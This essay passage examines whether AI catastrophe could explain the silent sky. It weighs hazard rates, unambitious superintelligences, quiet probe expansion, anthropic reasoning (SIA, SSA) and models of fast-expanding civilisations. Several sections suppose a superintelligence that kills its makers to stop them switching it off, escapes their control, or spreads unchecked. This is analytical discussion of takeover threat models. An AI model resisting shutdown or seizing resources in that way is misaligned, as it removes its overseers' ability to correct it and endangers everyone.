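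If 100 million civilisations enter the window and we expect fewer than one to survive it, the accumulated hazard has to exceed 18.4, because e<sup>−18.4</sup> is about one in 100 million. Over a five-year window, that is a hazard rate of about 3.7 a year, which means a fatal disaster would be due about every three months. Over a 50-year window, one would be due about every two years and nine months. Even if only 1,000 civilisations had ever reached our stage, one would have to be due about every nine months in a five-year window.

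These are averages over very different planets. Some civilisations presumably have a single government and no enemy to fight. Others might automate their factories early, so the window would be short or never open.

The disaster also has to leave no survivors who could rebuild. Hanson thought that refuges would protect people from most of the dangers left on his list, because a virus or a nuclear winter can't search for survivors. A less capable AI would be more likely to miss some people. One that could find and kill the people in every bunker, submarine and remote valley would need to be resourceful over a long period. That would make it much less likely to break down when the power fails, and more likely to outlive its makers and spread.

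Even human extinction might not keep Earth silent for good. Hanson asked whether it would stop other primates or mammals from evolving intelligence again, given that human-level intelligence appeared soon after brains of human size. Earth will probably remain habitable for complex life for hundreds of millions of years. A second civilisation would have to pass through the same window and might well fail too, but a planet that gets two or three attempts is less likely to stay silent.

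A war or a limited system could plausibly end many civilisations, and could even explain the silence if very few had ever reached our stage. But it is hard to see how either could end millions without exception.

### Machines that want very little

A superintelligence might outlive its makers but have no use for other stars. A commenter on Lewis's post imagined an AI told to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might stimulate the pleasure centres of everyone's brain, blow up the Sun to end the task sooner, and then shut down. Only the explosion might be visible from another galaxy.

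Another commenter replied that the machine would shut down only if it were satisfied that it had finished. If it was trying to maximise its chance of success, it would try to make sure that the Sun had really blown up and that no aliens would relight it. Probes would take few resources and could slightly improve its chances, so it would send them. Likewise, a machine that has to make exactly a trillion paperclips can always count them again, guard them better, or build more instruments in case the old ones were faulty.

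This argument applies to a machine that maximises its chance of success, but not to one that stops when success is likely enough. An AI that shuts down once it is 99.9 per cent sure it has succeeded has no reason to spread to other stars for the remaining 0.1 per cent. An AI that has to finish by a deadline has no reason to either. So it is quite possible that some superintelligences would never leave their home systems.

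It is more doubtful whether they would be common. *Note that AI is certainly not a great filter*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that the universe has a limited amount of usable energy and that a machine could do better at almost any goal if it had more. Stars waste most of their energy, so an AI with ambitious goals would have reason to at least turn them off and save the fuel for later. Another participant thought an AI could well wipe out its makers without going on to colonise the universe.

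A machine with modest goals might not be visible, but it would also be less likely to kill its makers. The usual reason to expect a superintelligence to kill them is that it could use the matter and energy they need to live. A machine whose goals require little matter or energy lacks that reason. It might still kill them to stop them switching it off, which would take no more than one planet's resources. But if preventing interference were reason enough to kill everyone on its own planet, the machine would have some reason to guard against interference from other planets too.

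A commenter on Lewis's post added that a machine that leaves the stars alone is "probably already someone's attempted" friendly AI, because its designers would have had to make a special effort to stop it from seeking more resources. On this view, a machine that killed its makers but did not spread to other stars had designers who succeeded at one part of making AI safe and failed at another.

That gives the best reason I can find to expect the same failure on many planets. Any nervous developer would think early on of limiting how much energy, money and computing power a system may acquire. If such limits often survived when other precautions failed, unsafe superintelligences might often be unambitious. But "often" is far from enough, because if even one in a million had open-ended goals, 100 million unsafe superintelligences would include a hundred that expanded.

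In 2023, the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio gave a different reason for expecting quiet machines. They argued that natural selection favoured both intelligence and aggression in our ancestors, whereas machines are designed and might be intelligent without being aggressive. Such machines need not want to expand, and might live quiet, contemplative lives. Rees and Livio are right not to assume that machines would share the motives of human conquerors. But even an unaggressive machine that only wanted to think could find more energy useful. Natural selection could also return once machines copied themselves with small variations, because those that made more copies would become more numerous, whatever temperament their first designers had intended.

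### Rational restraint

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov thinks intelligence may end a civilisation's expansion. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by Sergey Ivliev, Popov argued in 2026 that civilisations will become too complex for their members to plan for and will hand more of their important decisions to AI. If the desire to settle the galaxy comes mainly from prestige and romance, a rational AI adviser would have no reason to recommend it.

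A commenter on Armstrong's post had made a similar point about tombs. Modern states could easily afford to build one larger than the Egyptian pyramids, but no ruler of the last century is buried in one that size. The commenter added that the number of civilisations is finite, so if colonisation is unattractive enough, there could be none that colonise.

Popov's proposal does not require AI to cause a catastrophe. The makers might live happily for billions of years under the guidance of sensible machines. So even if he is right, his proposal is a rival explanation of the silence and does not support the filter claim. It could be adapted to an unsafe superintelligence that killed its makers and then had no reason to leave, but this would again require a machine with unusually modest goals.

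Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on what one wants. A machine that didn't care about glory might still want to survive. Staying in one place is dangerous in the long run, so it would have a reason to keep backups around other stars. Ivliev expresses this as

pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a local disaster that would end or reset the civilisation if it had no backups, V is the value it places on preserving itself and its knowledge, and c is the cost of the backup programme as a share of its energy budget.

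The resources needed could be tiny. Ivliev imagines a programme that sends one ten-kilogram probe a year for 10,000 years, one to each of the about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. The kinetic energy of one such probe at a hundredth of the speed of light is less than a ten-millionth of the energy humanity now uses in a year. If V is 1, meaning that survival is worth the whole budget, even a one in a million chance of disaster would justify the programme. Building and launching the probes would take more resources than this, but probably not enough to change the conclusion for a civilisation much richer than ours.

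The formula leaves out the chance that a backup fails and the chance that it does harm. If a local disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and a backup has a 10 per cent chance of preserving anything that mattered, the programme is worth 0.1 per cent of V. The machine then does better to stay at home if the chance that a distant copy will develop its own goals and return as a deadly rival is more than 0.1 per cent. A machine that had escaped its makers' control would have good reason to take this possibility seriously. It could not supervise a copy 50 light years away, because each question and answer would take a century.

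Carl Sagan and William Newman raised a related worry that self-replicating probes could spread through the galaxy like an infection. Ivliev accepts the danger but favours careful expansion, with limits on copying and regular checks, over a complete ban. He adds that advanced civilisations need not share values, so a single one that wants backups could seed a large region. Restraint would explain the silence only if every powerful machine judged its copies more dangerous than isolation. Even machines that reason well might disagree about this, because they would start with different goals and face different local dangers.

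### Expansion that nobody notices

Ivliev thinks a successful expansion would be quiet. The probes would be small, hibernate most of the time and communicate rarely. They would choose their destinations carefully, avoid disturbing living planets and limit how much they copied themselves. Even if each probe made just two or three others from local materials, they could establish between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years, none of which would give off enough heat for a survey of distant galaxies to detect.

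This weakens the visibility objection, because a machine could spread widely without dimming a single star. But Ivliev does not conclude that the galaxy is full of such probes. If an old civilisation within reach had got far enough to send them, he would expect at least a few traces in the Solar System or near neighbouring stars. He considers four explanations for the absence of any clear trace:

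- no such civilisation arose close enough to reach us
- the probes are much sparser than he expects
- they are here and we have not found them
- some universal social or ethical rule stops everyone from sending them

He prefers the first because it does not require many independent civilisations to cooperate, hide or share the same scruples. He thinks the filter comes before a civilisation can run a self-expanding, AI-controlled industry in space, a stage he guesses humanity might reach in 50 to 200 years. AI catastrophes could help stop civilisations from getting there, but only if they also destroyed the machines, and that explanation has all the difficulties of the short window.

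Quiet expansion could support the filter claim more directly only if machines that killed their makers expanded quietly and civilisations that survived did not. The opposite seems more likely. Ivliev's probes are quiet because they preserve life, avoid risk and use no more than they need. That sounds like a careful civilisation with safe machines, whereas a superintelligence that had consumed its makers' planet would have less reason to spare anyone else's. If both kinds expanded quietly, we would see nothing whether or not AI had killed its makers.

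Astronomers have hardly begun to look for artefacts on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits, where a small dead probe might survive for a very long time. A thorough search of these places that found nothing would count against quiet expansion much more than the infrared surveys do.

### Machines that silence everyone else

The remaining possibility is that something stops the few civilisations in every million that would otherwise expand. In Bailey's version of the AI filter, hostile machines hunt them down. A more elaborate version, from the discussion under Lewis's post, is that the first lasting civilisation in the galaxy spread everywhere but wanted to preserve what it found, so it buried outposts deep in the crust of every planet, including Earth. The outposts have watched the whole of history and cannot be fooled, and they destroy any new civilisation that becomes both able and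 inclined to turn the galaxy into something else.

Other commenters considered whether civilisations might hide from each other without such police. One proposed a game in which 100 players sit in separate rooms. One player is the strongest, but nobody knows which. Each player chooses to expand or hide. If the strongest player expands, it wins a large prize and the others get nothing. If the strongest hides, everyone who hid gets a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing.

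When the other 99 players hide, a player who also hides is certain of the small prize, while one who expands has a one in a hundred chance of the large one. Expanding therefore gains more on average only if the large prize is more than 100 times the small one. Another commenter argued that it would be, since hidden civilisations let most of the stars' energy go to waste. A cautious player might still prefer to hide, just as most people would refuse a plan with a 50% chance of settling Mars and a 50% chance of wiping out humanity. But a machine that values twice the resources exactly twice as much would expand if the large prize were that big. People who worry about a superintelligence consuming the world usually have this kind of machine in mind, so the superintelligence they fear is among the least likely to hide.

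It is also hard for a civilisation to hide while expanding. Another participant in the discussion noted that collecting energy from stars gives off heat that is visible from far away and hard to conceal. If some civilisations took the risk of expanding, an older one would have to reveal itself to stop them, so the explanation would still depend on one civilisation policing others.

The police explanation has a major advantage, because the first machine to spread could impose its rule on everyone who came later, so millions of civilisations would not have to make the same mistake or reach the same decision. But that machine would have to behave very oddly. It would have to occupy every planet without leaving a visible mark on any of them. It would also have to let life evolve for billions of years and intervene only at the last moment, although sterilising the planets at the start would have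 prevented all future rivals with much less effort. No observation rules out such a machine, but none suggests that it exists either. If it did exist, most civilisations would die because they tried to expand, whether or not their own AI was safe.

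## Does the silent sky need a filter ahead of us?

AI catastrophes can explain the silent sky only if there were other civilisations for them to end. Garrett's figures imply 100 million in the Milky Way alone, but such totals come from multiplying guesses, and a single total doesn't show how little anyone knows about some of those guessed values. When the estimate includes that uncertainty, we could easily be alone even if no filter lies ahead of us.

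### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Suppose a galaxy has a billion suitable planets, and a planet must pass three steps to produce a civilisation. Each step is either easy, with one planet in ten passing it, or nearly impossible, with one in a billion passing it. Biologists don't know which, and they give the two possibilities even odds, independently for each step.

There is a one in eight chance that all three steps are easy, in which case the galaxy has about a million civilisations. Otherwise at least one step is nearly impossible, and the galaxy almost certainly has none. The average is therefore 125,000 civilisations, even though there is about an 87 per cent chance that there are none.

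Someone who gave each step its average chance of about one in 20 would also get 125,000 and conclude that an empty galaxy was practically impossible. The mistake is to treat ignorance about a law of nature as variation between planets, because if a step is nearly impossible, it is nearly impossible on all billion planets.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, give an example with nine factors, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If each factor takes its middle value, 0.1, the chance of a civilisation per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none would be 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. When they drew each factor at random from its range instead, the galaxy was empty 21 per cent of the time.

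### Ranges in place of guesses

Sandberg and his co-authors first applied this to the Drake equation by collecting published estimates of each factor and combining them at random. The average result was 53 million detectable civilisations in the galaxy and the median was 100, but 30 per cent of the combinations gave fewer than one, which they count as us being alone in the galaxy. In 10 per cent, we were alone in the observable universe.

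People who publish estimates may all be overconfident, so the second method relies on the authors' own judgement of which values science has not ruled out. They let most of the factors vary over one to three powers of ten, and the lifetime of a civilisation over eight, from 100 years to ten billion. They treat every power of ten within each range as equally likely.

Sandberg and colleagues gave a far wider range to the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises. That fraction depends on how often the right molecules come together in a given volume, what volume of suitable material a planet has, and how long the conditions last. The volume of material alone could vary by 20 powers of ten. Nobody knows how complicated the first chemical systems capable of evolving had to be, and the chance of assembling one at random falls exponentially with its size. They set the median at one origin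 of life per planet, which is optimistic, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

The average number of civilisations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Setting every factor except the origin of life to its most optimistic published value lowers these chances only to 41 and 32 per cent, so the result comes mostly from our ignorance about how life begins.

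### What the silence changes

These percentages leave out the fact that we have seen nobody. Sandberg and colleagues then added that evidence in several forms, one at a time:

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median fraction of planets with life | Median lifetime in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
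| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 450,000 |
| No civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10<sup>−19</sup> | 900,000 |
| No settlers have reached us | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10<sup>−38</sup> | 1 million |

Hearing nothing from nearby stars is weak evidence for a filter, because silence was likely anyway. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which planets move at random between having no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age". We can detect a Space Age civilisation only within a limited distance, and only if its signals reached us during the roughly 65 years in which we could have noticed them. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance of contact by now is below 42 per cent, or below 6 per cent if planets typically need 4.5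 billion years to reach a Space Age, as Earth did. But the model has no settlers or probes, so it explains why we have heard nothing but not why nobody has arrived.

The absence of alien settlers is much stronger evidence, and nearly all of its effect is to lower estimates of how often life begins. Evidence that a product of several factors is small most reduces the estimate of the most uncertain factor, which here is the origin of life. The median estimate of how long civilisations last hardly changes, so Sandberg and colleagues call the silence "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

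The formula for silent ruin in the previous section gives an idea of how weak the evidence from the silent sky is. On their ranges, the chance that no other civilisation has ever arisen in the Milky Way is about 44 per cent. Someone who starts with a 10 per cent chance that all civilisations end in silent ruin, and who thinks any others would otherwise have become visible, should raise that chance to about 20 per cent. The rise would be much larger, to 92 per cent, for someone who was 99 per cent sure that civilisations were common.

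Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than seven powers of ten, or if the fraction of civilisations that become detectable were radically uncertain. They let that fraction vary only between 1% and 100%. People who suspect that a general law stops practically every civilisation would reject that range as too narrow, and would take the silence as stronger evidence of a filter ahead of us.

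The calculation also treats the factors as independent. Verendel and Häggström found that if they are, discovering primitive life elsewhere lowers our expected chance of getting through the rest of the filter, which is why Bostrom hoped that Mars was barren. But they also considered an extreme case in which life is equally likely to arise, to reach our stage and to get past it. In that case, evidence that life starts easily would be good news about our future.

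### How wide should the range be?

The choice of 50 powers of ten is a judgement open to objection. The fraction of planets with life can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily small, so widening the range mostly adds cases in which the galaxy is empty. Learning that life might use several kinds of chemistry could even make it seem more likely that we are alone, because it adds uncertainty, although more ways for life to start should make it more common.

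The following figures show how much depends on this choice, with the other ranges unchanged:

| Assumption about the origin of life | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Rate with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten | 52% | 38% |
| Rate with a standard deviation of 22 powers of ten | 48% | 26% |
| Life on anything from one planet in a million to all of them | 44% | practically 0 |
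| Life on anything from one planet in 100 to all of them | 20% | 0 |

Only extreme uncertainty about the origin of life makes it plausible that we are alone in the observable universe. Being alone in the galaxy is plausible without it, and even in the last row, an empty galaxy would not be very surprising.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* repeats the calculation and gives the figures in the second row. They differ from the original figures, apparently because the paper takes the 50 to be in natural-log units, which makes it about 22 powers of ten. The paper also counts humanity's existence as evidence against the smallest values, which lowers the chance that we are alone to 32 per cent for the galaxy and 2.4 per cent for the observable universe. Many writers deny that our existence can count in this way.

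A range as narrow as the one in the last row would need strong evidence. Lineweaver and Davis offered some in 2002. They argued from how soon life appeared on Earth that, with 95 per cent confidence, it arises on more than 13 per cent of Earth-like planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that they started by treating every fraction between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Anyone who does that is 99 per cent sure, before looking at any evidence, that life arises on more than one planet in 100.

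Other starting assumptions give very different answers. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) argues that we should expect life to arise on nearly all similar planets or on nearly none, just as a chemist who adds an unknown compound to many identical beakers of water should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in nearly none. Brian Lacki, in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), treats even the number of zeros in the probability as uncertain by powers of ten, and gets only a 15 per cent chance that life has arisen on any other planet in the universe. Because there is no complete theory of how life begins, Balbi and Lingam tried three starting assumptions in *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023), and their lower limit for the probability of life depends strongly on which one they used. Until chemists have such a theory, it would be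 rash to insist that the galaxy must once have been full of civilisations.

### A few very unlikely steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter gave a separate reason for thinking that civilisations are rare, based on when we appeared. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) explain and then criticise his argument in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years in total, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. Carter assumed that the time evolution typically needs to produce observers is unrelated to the lifetime of stars. If that time were much shorter than ten billion years, we should expect to have appeared when the Sun was much younger. It would be a coincidence if it were about equal to the Sun's lifetime. So Carter concluded that evolution typically needs far longer than a star's lifetime,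 and that observers arise only on the rare planets where it is unusually quick.

He attributed the delay to a few hard steps, each of which is essential for observers like us and typically takes longer than the time available. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. Among planets that finish within a habitable period T, the average finishing time is therefore

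T × n/(n + 1)

One hard step puts the average arrival time halfway through the habitable period, and five put it 83 per cent of the way through. Carter proposed one or two. Later models suggest that Earth will become uninhabitable, at least for most plants, in about 1 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun burns out. On that estimate, we arrived 71 to 82 per cent of the way through, which fits two to five steps, although a single arrival time can't determine the number of steps.

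The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Wilman and colleagues say the origin of complex cells is the most commonly suggested early filter. Each of the five seems to have happened only once. The gaps between them average 840 million years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. The model predicts roughly equal gaps, as with the hardest locks in Hanson's example.

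As with the locks, the timing can't show how improbable the steps were, because the planets that completed them would have much the same history whether the steps were hard or far harder. If five steps each took 50 billion years on average, about one planet in seven million would complete them within 5.6 billion years. The Milky Way may have had a billion suitable planets, so well over a hundred would have succeeded, and we would still need to explain why none of them spread. If each step took 50 trillion years, the chance per planet would be about 10<sup>−22</sup>, and we would almost certainly be alone.

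### Were the steps hard?

Mills, a geobiologist, and his co-authors propose that there may have been no hard steps. The candidate steps need not have been unlikely just because each seems to have happened only once.

Evidence of other occurrences may have disappeared. The ancestor of plants and many algae gained photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have noticed a second case.

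The first success may also have prevented others. Early oxygen-producing bacteria could have outcompeted any newcomers that had not yet perfected their chemistry. The oxygen then destroyed the conditions in which life had formed, so life could not start again even if it had started easily the first time.

Carter found it hard to think of anything that could have made us arrive so late, but Mills and colleagues suggest that the environment delayed us. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen reached nearly its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of that level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Earth therefore could not have supported us for roughly the first 91 per cent of its history. Complex cells and animals probably also had to wait for oxygen, though biologists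 disagree about how much animals needed.

The alternative works only if the rise of oxygen was likely. Mills and colleagues cite models in which oxygen eventually rises once photosynthesis exists. But if its rise required a planet with an unusual mass, composition or orbit, the hard step would be geological instead of biological. Oxygen also took most of Earth's habitable lifetime to build up, which would be a mild coincidence unless it often builds up sooner on other planets.

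The paper doesn't claim to refute Carter, and it suggests a test. If the origin of life is hard, astronomers should rarely find signs of life in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If photosynthesis is the obstacle, they should find many planets with life but little oxygen. If no step is hard, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older planets, and so should signs of technology.

So far the reassessment removes a reason to believe in an early filter, but it does not show that life or intelligence is common. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* already includes in its ranges the possibility that life arises on nearly every suitable planet. But if later evidence reduced the chance that we are the galaxy's first civilisation from 44 to 10 per cent, the person who initially gave silent ruin a 10 per cent chance should raise that to 53 per cent, instead of 20, after taking the silence into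 account.

### Late filters other than AI

Even if most of the filter is ahead of us, it need not be AI. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that civilisations die out because they stop having enough children. The world's fertility rate fell from 5.3 births per woman in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. If the rate settled at 1.35, in his model the population would fall to ten million around 2550 and to 10,000 around the year 3000. At 0.6, it would reach 10,000 by 2434. He expects other intelligent species to follow the same path, since they too would learn to keep their young alive and control reproduction.

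The decline in fertility is real, but extinction requires low fertility to continue for centuries in every community. A group of 10,000 people that grew by one per cent a year would number about 210 million after a thousand years, so one such group on a planet would be enough to prevent extinction. Dougan also has to explain why machines don't carry on. He suggests that they never become conscious, and that they stop working once their owners are gone. But bacteria copy themselves without being conscious, and a probe would not need to be conscious to do the same.

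*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) offers an explanation that doesn't require extinction. Exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation, so those that attempt it collapse and the others never fill the galaxy. This argument could well rule out rapid colonisation, but it is less convincing against slow growth over billions of years. A civilisation that doubled its number of settled star systems once every 100 million years would still reach 100 billion of them in about 3.7 billion years.

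## What can observers infer from their own existence?

If we may well be alone, the silent sky is only weak evidence of a filter ahead of us. But we know that at least one planet, our own, has produced a technological civilisation. Every civilisation could say the same of its own planet, so some writers think we can't infer anything from this about how common civilisations are. Others think we should expect to live in a universe with many civilisations like ours, because such a universe offers more chances for someone like us to exist. If they are right, the silent sky is bad news, because it means almost none of those civilisations went on to expand.

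### Two rules for reasoning about observers

Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* borrows an example from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and are in one of the rooms, but you haven't seen its number. How likely is it that the coin landed tails?

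The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that you should favour possible worlds in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. Tails produces a hundred times as many people who could be you, so under SIA the chance of tails is about 99 per cent. If you then learn that your room number is 10 or lower, the chance returns to 50 per cent, because ten people are in that situation whether the coin lands heads or tails.

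The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in a chosen class, the reference class. Under SSA, the chance of tails is 50 per cent before you see the number, because someone would be in your position either way. A low number is certain after heads but has only a one in a hundred chance after tails, so seeing one reduces the chance of tails to about 1 per cent.

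Applying SSA to birth order instead of room numbers leads to the doomsday argument. We are among the first hundred billion or so humans. That would be unremarkable if humanity ended soon, but surprising if trillions more were still to be born, so under SSA we should consider an early end more likely. SIA cancels this effect because it favours histories with more people, which makes a longer history more likely by the same factor before we consider our birth order.

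### Three worlds and five observers

Hanson accepted SIA and rejected the doomsday argument. Grace (2010) then showed in *SIA doomsday* that combining SIA with the Great Filter produces another doomsday argument.

Hanson's *Very Bad News* describes Katja Grace's diagram of three possible worlds, each with three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and between intelligence and the colonisation of space in the third. Only one planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, but all three do in the third, so three of the five planets at our stage are in the world with a late filter. If the worlds were equally likely initially, the chance of a late filter rises from a third to three fifths under the self-indication assumption (SIA).

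Grace used so few planets only for simplicity. With realistic numbers, the effect is enormous. In a passage that Xu quotes, she considers someone who gives a one in a billion chance that half the filter lies ahead, and who otherwise expects the future part to be no more than a factor of ten. After applying SIA, this person should be fairly confident that half the filter lies ahead.

If the whole filter is a factor of 10<sup>22</sup>, as in Hanson's illustration, then a future filter of 10<sup>11</sup> leaves a factor of 10<sup>11</sup> behind us, while a future filter of ten leaves 10<sup>21</sup> behind us. Ten billion times as many civilisations therefore reach our stage in the world with the large future filter. Multiplying that world's initial odds of one in a billion by ten billion gives odds of ten to one, or a probability of about 91 per cent.

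Hanson wrote that he would now "drastically increase" his estimate of the risk to humanity's existence and that he was far more eager to improve refuges.

SIA has a similar effect on the earlier example, in which civilisations were equally likely to be common or rare. There, an empty sky raised the chance of silent ruin from 10 to 18 per cent. Suppose "common" means a million times as many civilisations as "rare". Under SIA, the chance of silent ruin rises to 99.999 per cent, because if a world has many civilisations and an empty sky, they must all end in silent ruin. The chances of safe expansion and unsafe expansion each fall below one in 200,000.

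### Does the argument depend on when we exist?

Armstrong at first accepted Grace's argument, then criticised it in *SIA won't doom you*. His first objection was that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. A civilisation that arose two thousand years after the galaxy formed would have no reason to expect other civilisations, so it could infer nothing about a filter from an empty sky, while one that arose after a trillion years would have overwhelming evidence of a filter. He concluded that we should compare ourselves only with civilisations that reached our stage at about the same time.

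Armstrong gave an example in which this matters. In it, life needs several billion years to get started but nothing ever stops it, and the galaxy has just filled with civilisations at our level. SIA makes this world more likely too, although it has no filter. Grace replied that we only need to use SIA to draw conclusions about the present and the past. If many civilisations have reached our stage and none has expanded, the obstacle is probably still there. For Armstrong's example to work, nearly all civilisations would have to reach our stage almost simultaneously. A head start of ten million years is short on the galaxy's timescale, but it would have been enough for some of them to spread.

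Armstrong also constructed sets of worlds in which SIA left the odds of an early and a late filter unchanged, by including early-filter worlds with twice as many civilisations at our stage as others. Grace answered that SIA still favours a late filter among worlds of any given size, and that one could avoid almost any conclusion from evidence by choosing such unusual examples. Armstrong himself expected that a fuller analysis would leave a slightly higher chance of doom.

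*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raised, and later withdrew, a different objection. It was that we know we live on Earth, with its particular continents and history, and only one civilisation could be us, so the number of others seems irrelevant. But suppose Earth is one of four planets, and life appears on one of them if the filter is early and on all four if it is late. Earth then has a one in four chance of having life under the early filter, and is certain to have it under the late one. So finding ourselves on Earth favours the late filter by four to one, even though nobody on another planet could be us.

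### What SSA implies about machines

Grace later applied SIA, SSA and a third rule in a thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010). All three implied a greater risk of human extinction than we would otherwise expect, although SSA gave different results with some parameters. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, Grace explained that SSA's results depend on the reference class. SSA implies little about our future if the class contains only observers at our stage, but it leads to the doomsday argument if the class also includes our descendants.

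Whether machines count as observers makes an important difference to the threshold claim. Suppose silent ruin, unsafe expansion and safe expansion are equally likely beforehand, and safe expansion would eventually produce 1,000 times as many people as have lived so far. If the machines in an unsafe expansion are not observers, human history is equally short in silent ruin and unsafe expansion, so SSA gives each about a 50 per cent chance and safe expansion only about 0.05 per cent. If the machines are observers and are as numerous as the people in a safe expansion, SSA gives unsafe and safe expansion about a 0.1 per cent chance each.

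SSA could therefore support the threshold claim through machines that spread, whereas SIA combined with an empty sky counts against such machines. But SSA's support depends on whether the machines are conscious and belong in the reference class, and nobody knows how to settle either question.

### Fast expansion hides itself

The argument so far has assumed that we would notice machines that expanded. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, analyse when this is true. In their model, some civilisations send self-reproducing craft to other galaxies and take over everything they reach. Each civilisation's territory grows as a sphere at a constant speed v, written as a fraction of the speed of light.

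Let a be the rate at which expanding civilisations appear in a given volume of space, and let s be a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The product as is the expected number of expanding civilisations that began near enough and early enough for their light to have reached us. A fraction v<sup>3</sup> of them would already have arrived. The model gives:

- share of space still unoccupied = e<sup>−av³s</sup>
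- expected number of expanding civilisations visible from a given point = a(1 − v<sup>3</sup>)s

With as equal to 1, the results are:

| Speed of expansion | Share of space unoccupied | Expected number visible | Chance that an observer in unoccupied space sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.88 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 0.27 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 38% | 0.03 | 97% |

Civilisations that expand faster occupy more of the universe but are less likely to be seen. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and travels at half the speed of light arrives a billion years after its light does. At 0.9 of the speed of light, the gap is about 110 million years, and at 0.99 it is about ten million. Observers like us can exist only before the civilisation arrives, so they have little time to see one that travels at almost the speed of light.

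The empty sky is therefore weaker evidence against expanding AI than the visibility objection suggests. With as = 10 and v = 0.99, only about 0.006 per cent of space would be unoccupied, yet about three quarters of observers in that space would see an empty sky. But speed can't hide expanding civilisations that began in our own galaxy millions of years ago. Expanding civilisations can exist unseen only if they start rarely enough to leave some regions of space empty.

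### The chance of expanding

Olson and Ord use SIA to revise two estimates, the speed v and the chance q that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. If civilisations reach our stage at a rate g, expanding ones appear at a rate gq. The number of civilisations that find themselves in empty space, as we do, is then proportional to

g × e<sup>−gqv³s</sup>

A higher g means more civilisations at our stage, but if g is too high, those that expand fill the universe and leave no room for newcomers. The number at our stage is greatest when g equals 1/(qv<sup>3</sup>s). Halving q doubles both this value of g and the resulting number of civilisations. Olson and Ord treat every power of ten for g within a very wide range as equally likely. Averaging over that range, they find that SIA changes a prior probability P(q) to one proportional to P(q)/q, and P(v) to one proportional to P(v)/v<sup>3</sup>.

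Suppose q, our chance of expanding, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01. Dividing the probability of each value by q gives weights in the ratio 2 to 100, so the probability that q is 0.01 rises from 50 to 98 per cent. Our expected chance of expanding falls from about 26 per cent to 2 per cent.

The effect on estimates of expansion speed is even stronger. Olson and Ord imagine someone who hears two equally convincing lectures, one arguing that the fastest practical expansion is at 0.1 of the speed of light and the other that it is at 0.9. Under SIA, this person should be 99.9 per cent sure of the lower speed, because slower expansion leaves far more room for civilisations like ours.

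Finding no expanding civilisations reverses the effect on speed but not on q. Slow expanders would be easy to see, so if SIA leads us to expect many of them, seeing none is a surprise. If a survey that could have detected every expanding civilisation whose light has reached us finds none, P(v) returns to its original value. If the survey could have detected half of them, the person who heard the two lectures should put the chance of the lower speed at about 63 per cent. But P(q)/q does not change, whatever the survey finds. In the model, only humanity's own successful expansion would restore the original estimate of q, and that would come too late for the estimate to help us.

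Olson and Ord connect a low q with the danger to humanity by dividing q into a series of challenges that every civilisation must pass. These might include surviving until the necessary technology exists and choosing to expand. SIA lowers the estimated chance of passing each challenge, so they conclude that it raises the estimated existential risk from every independent source that all civilisations share.

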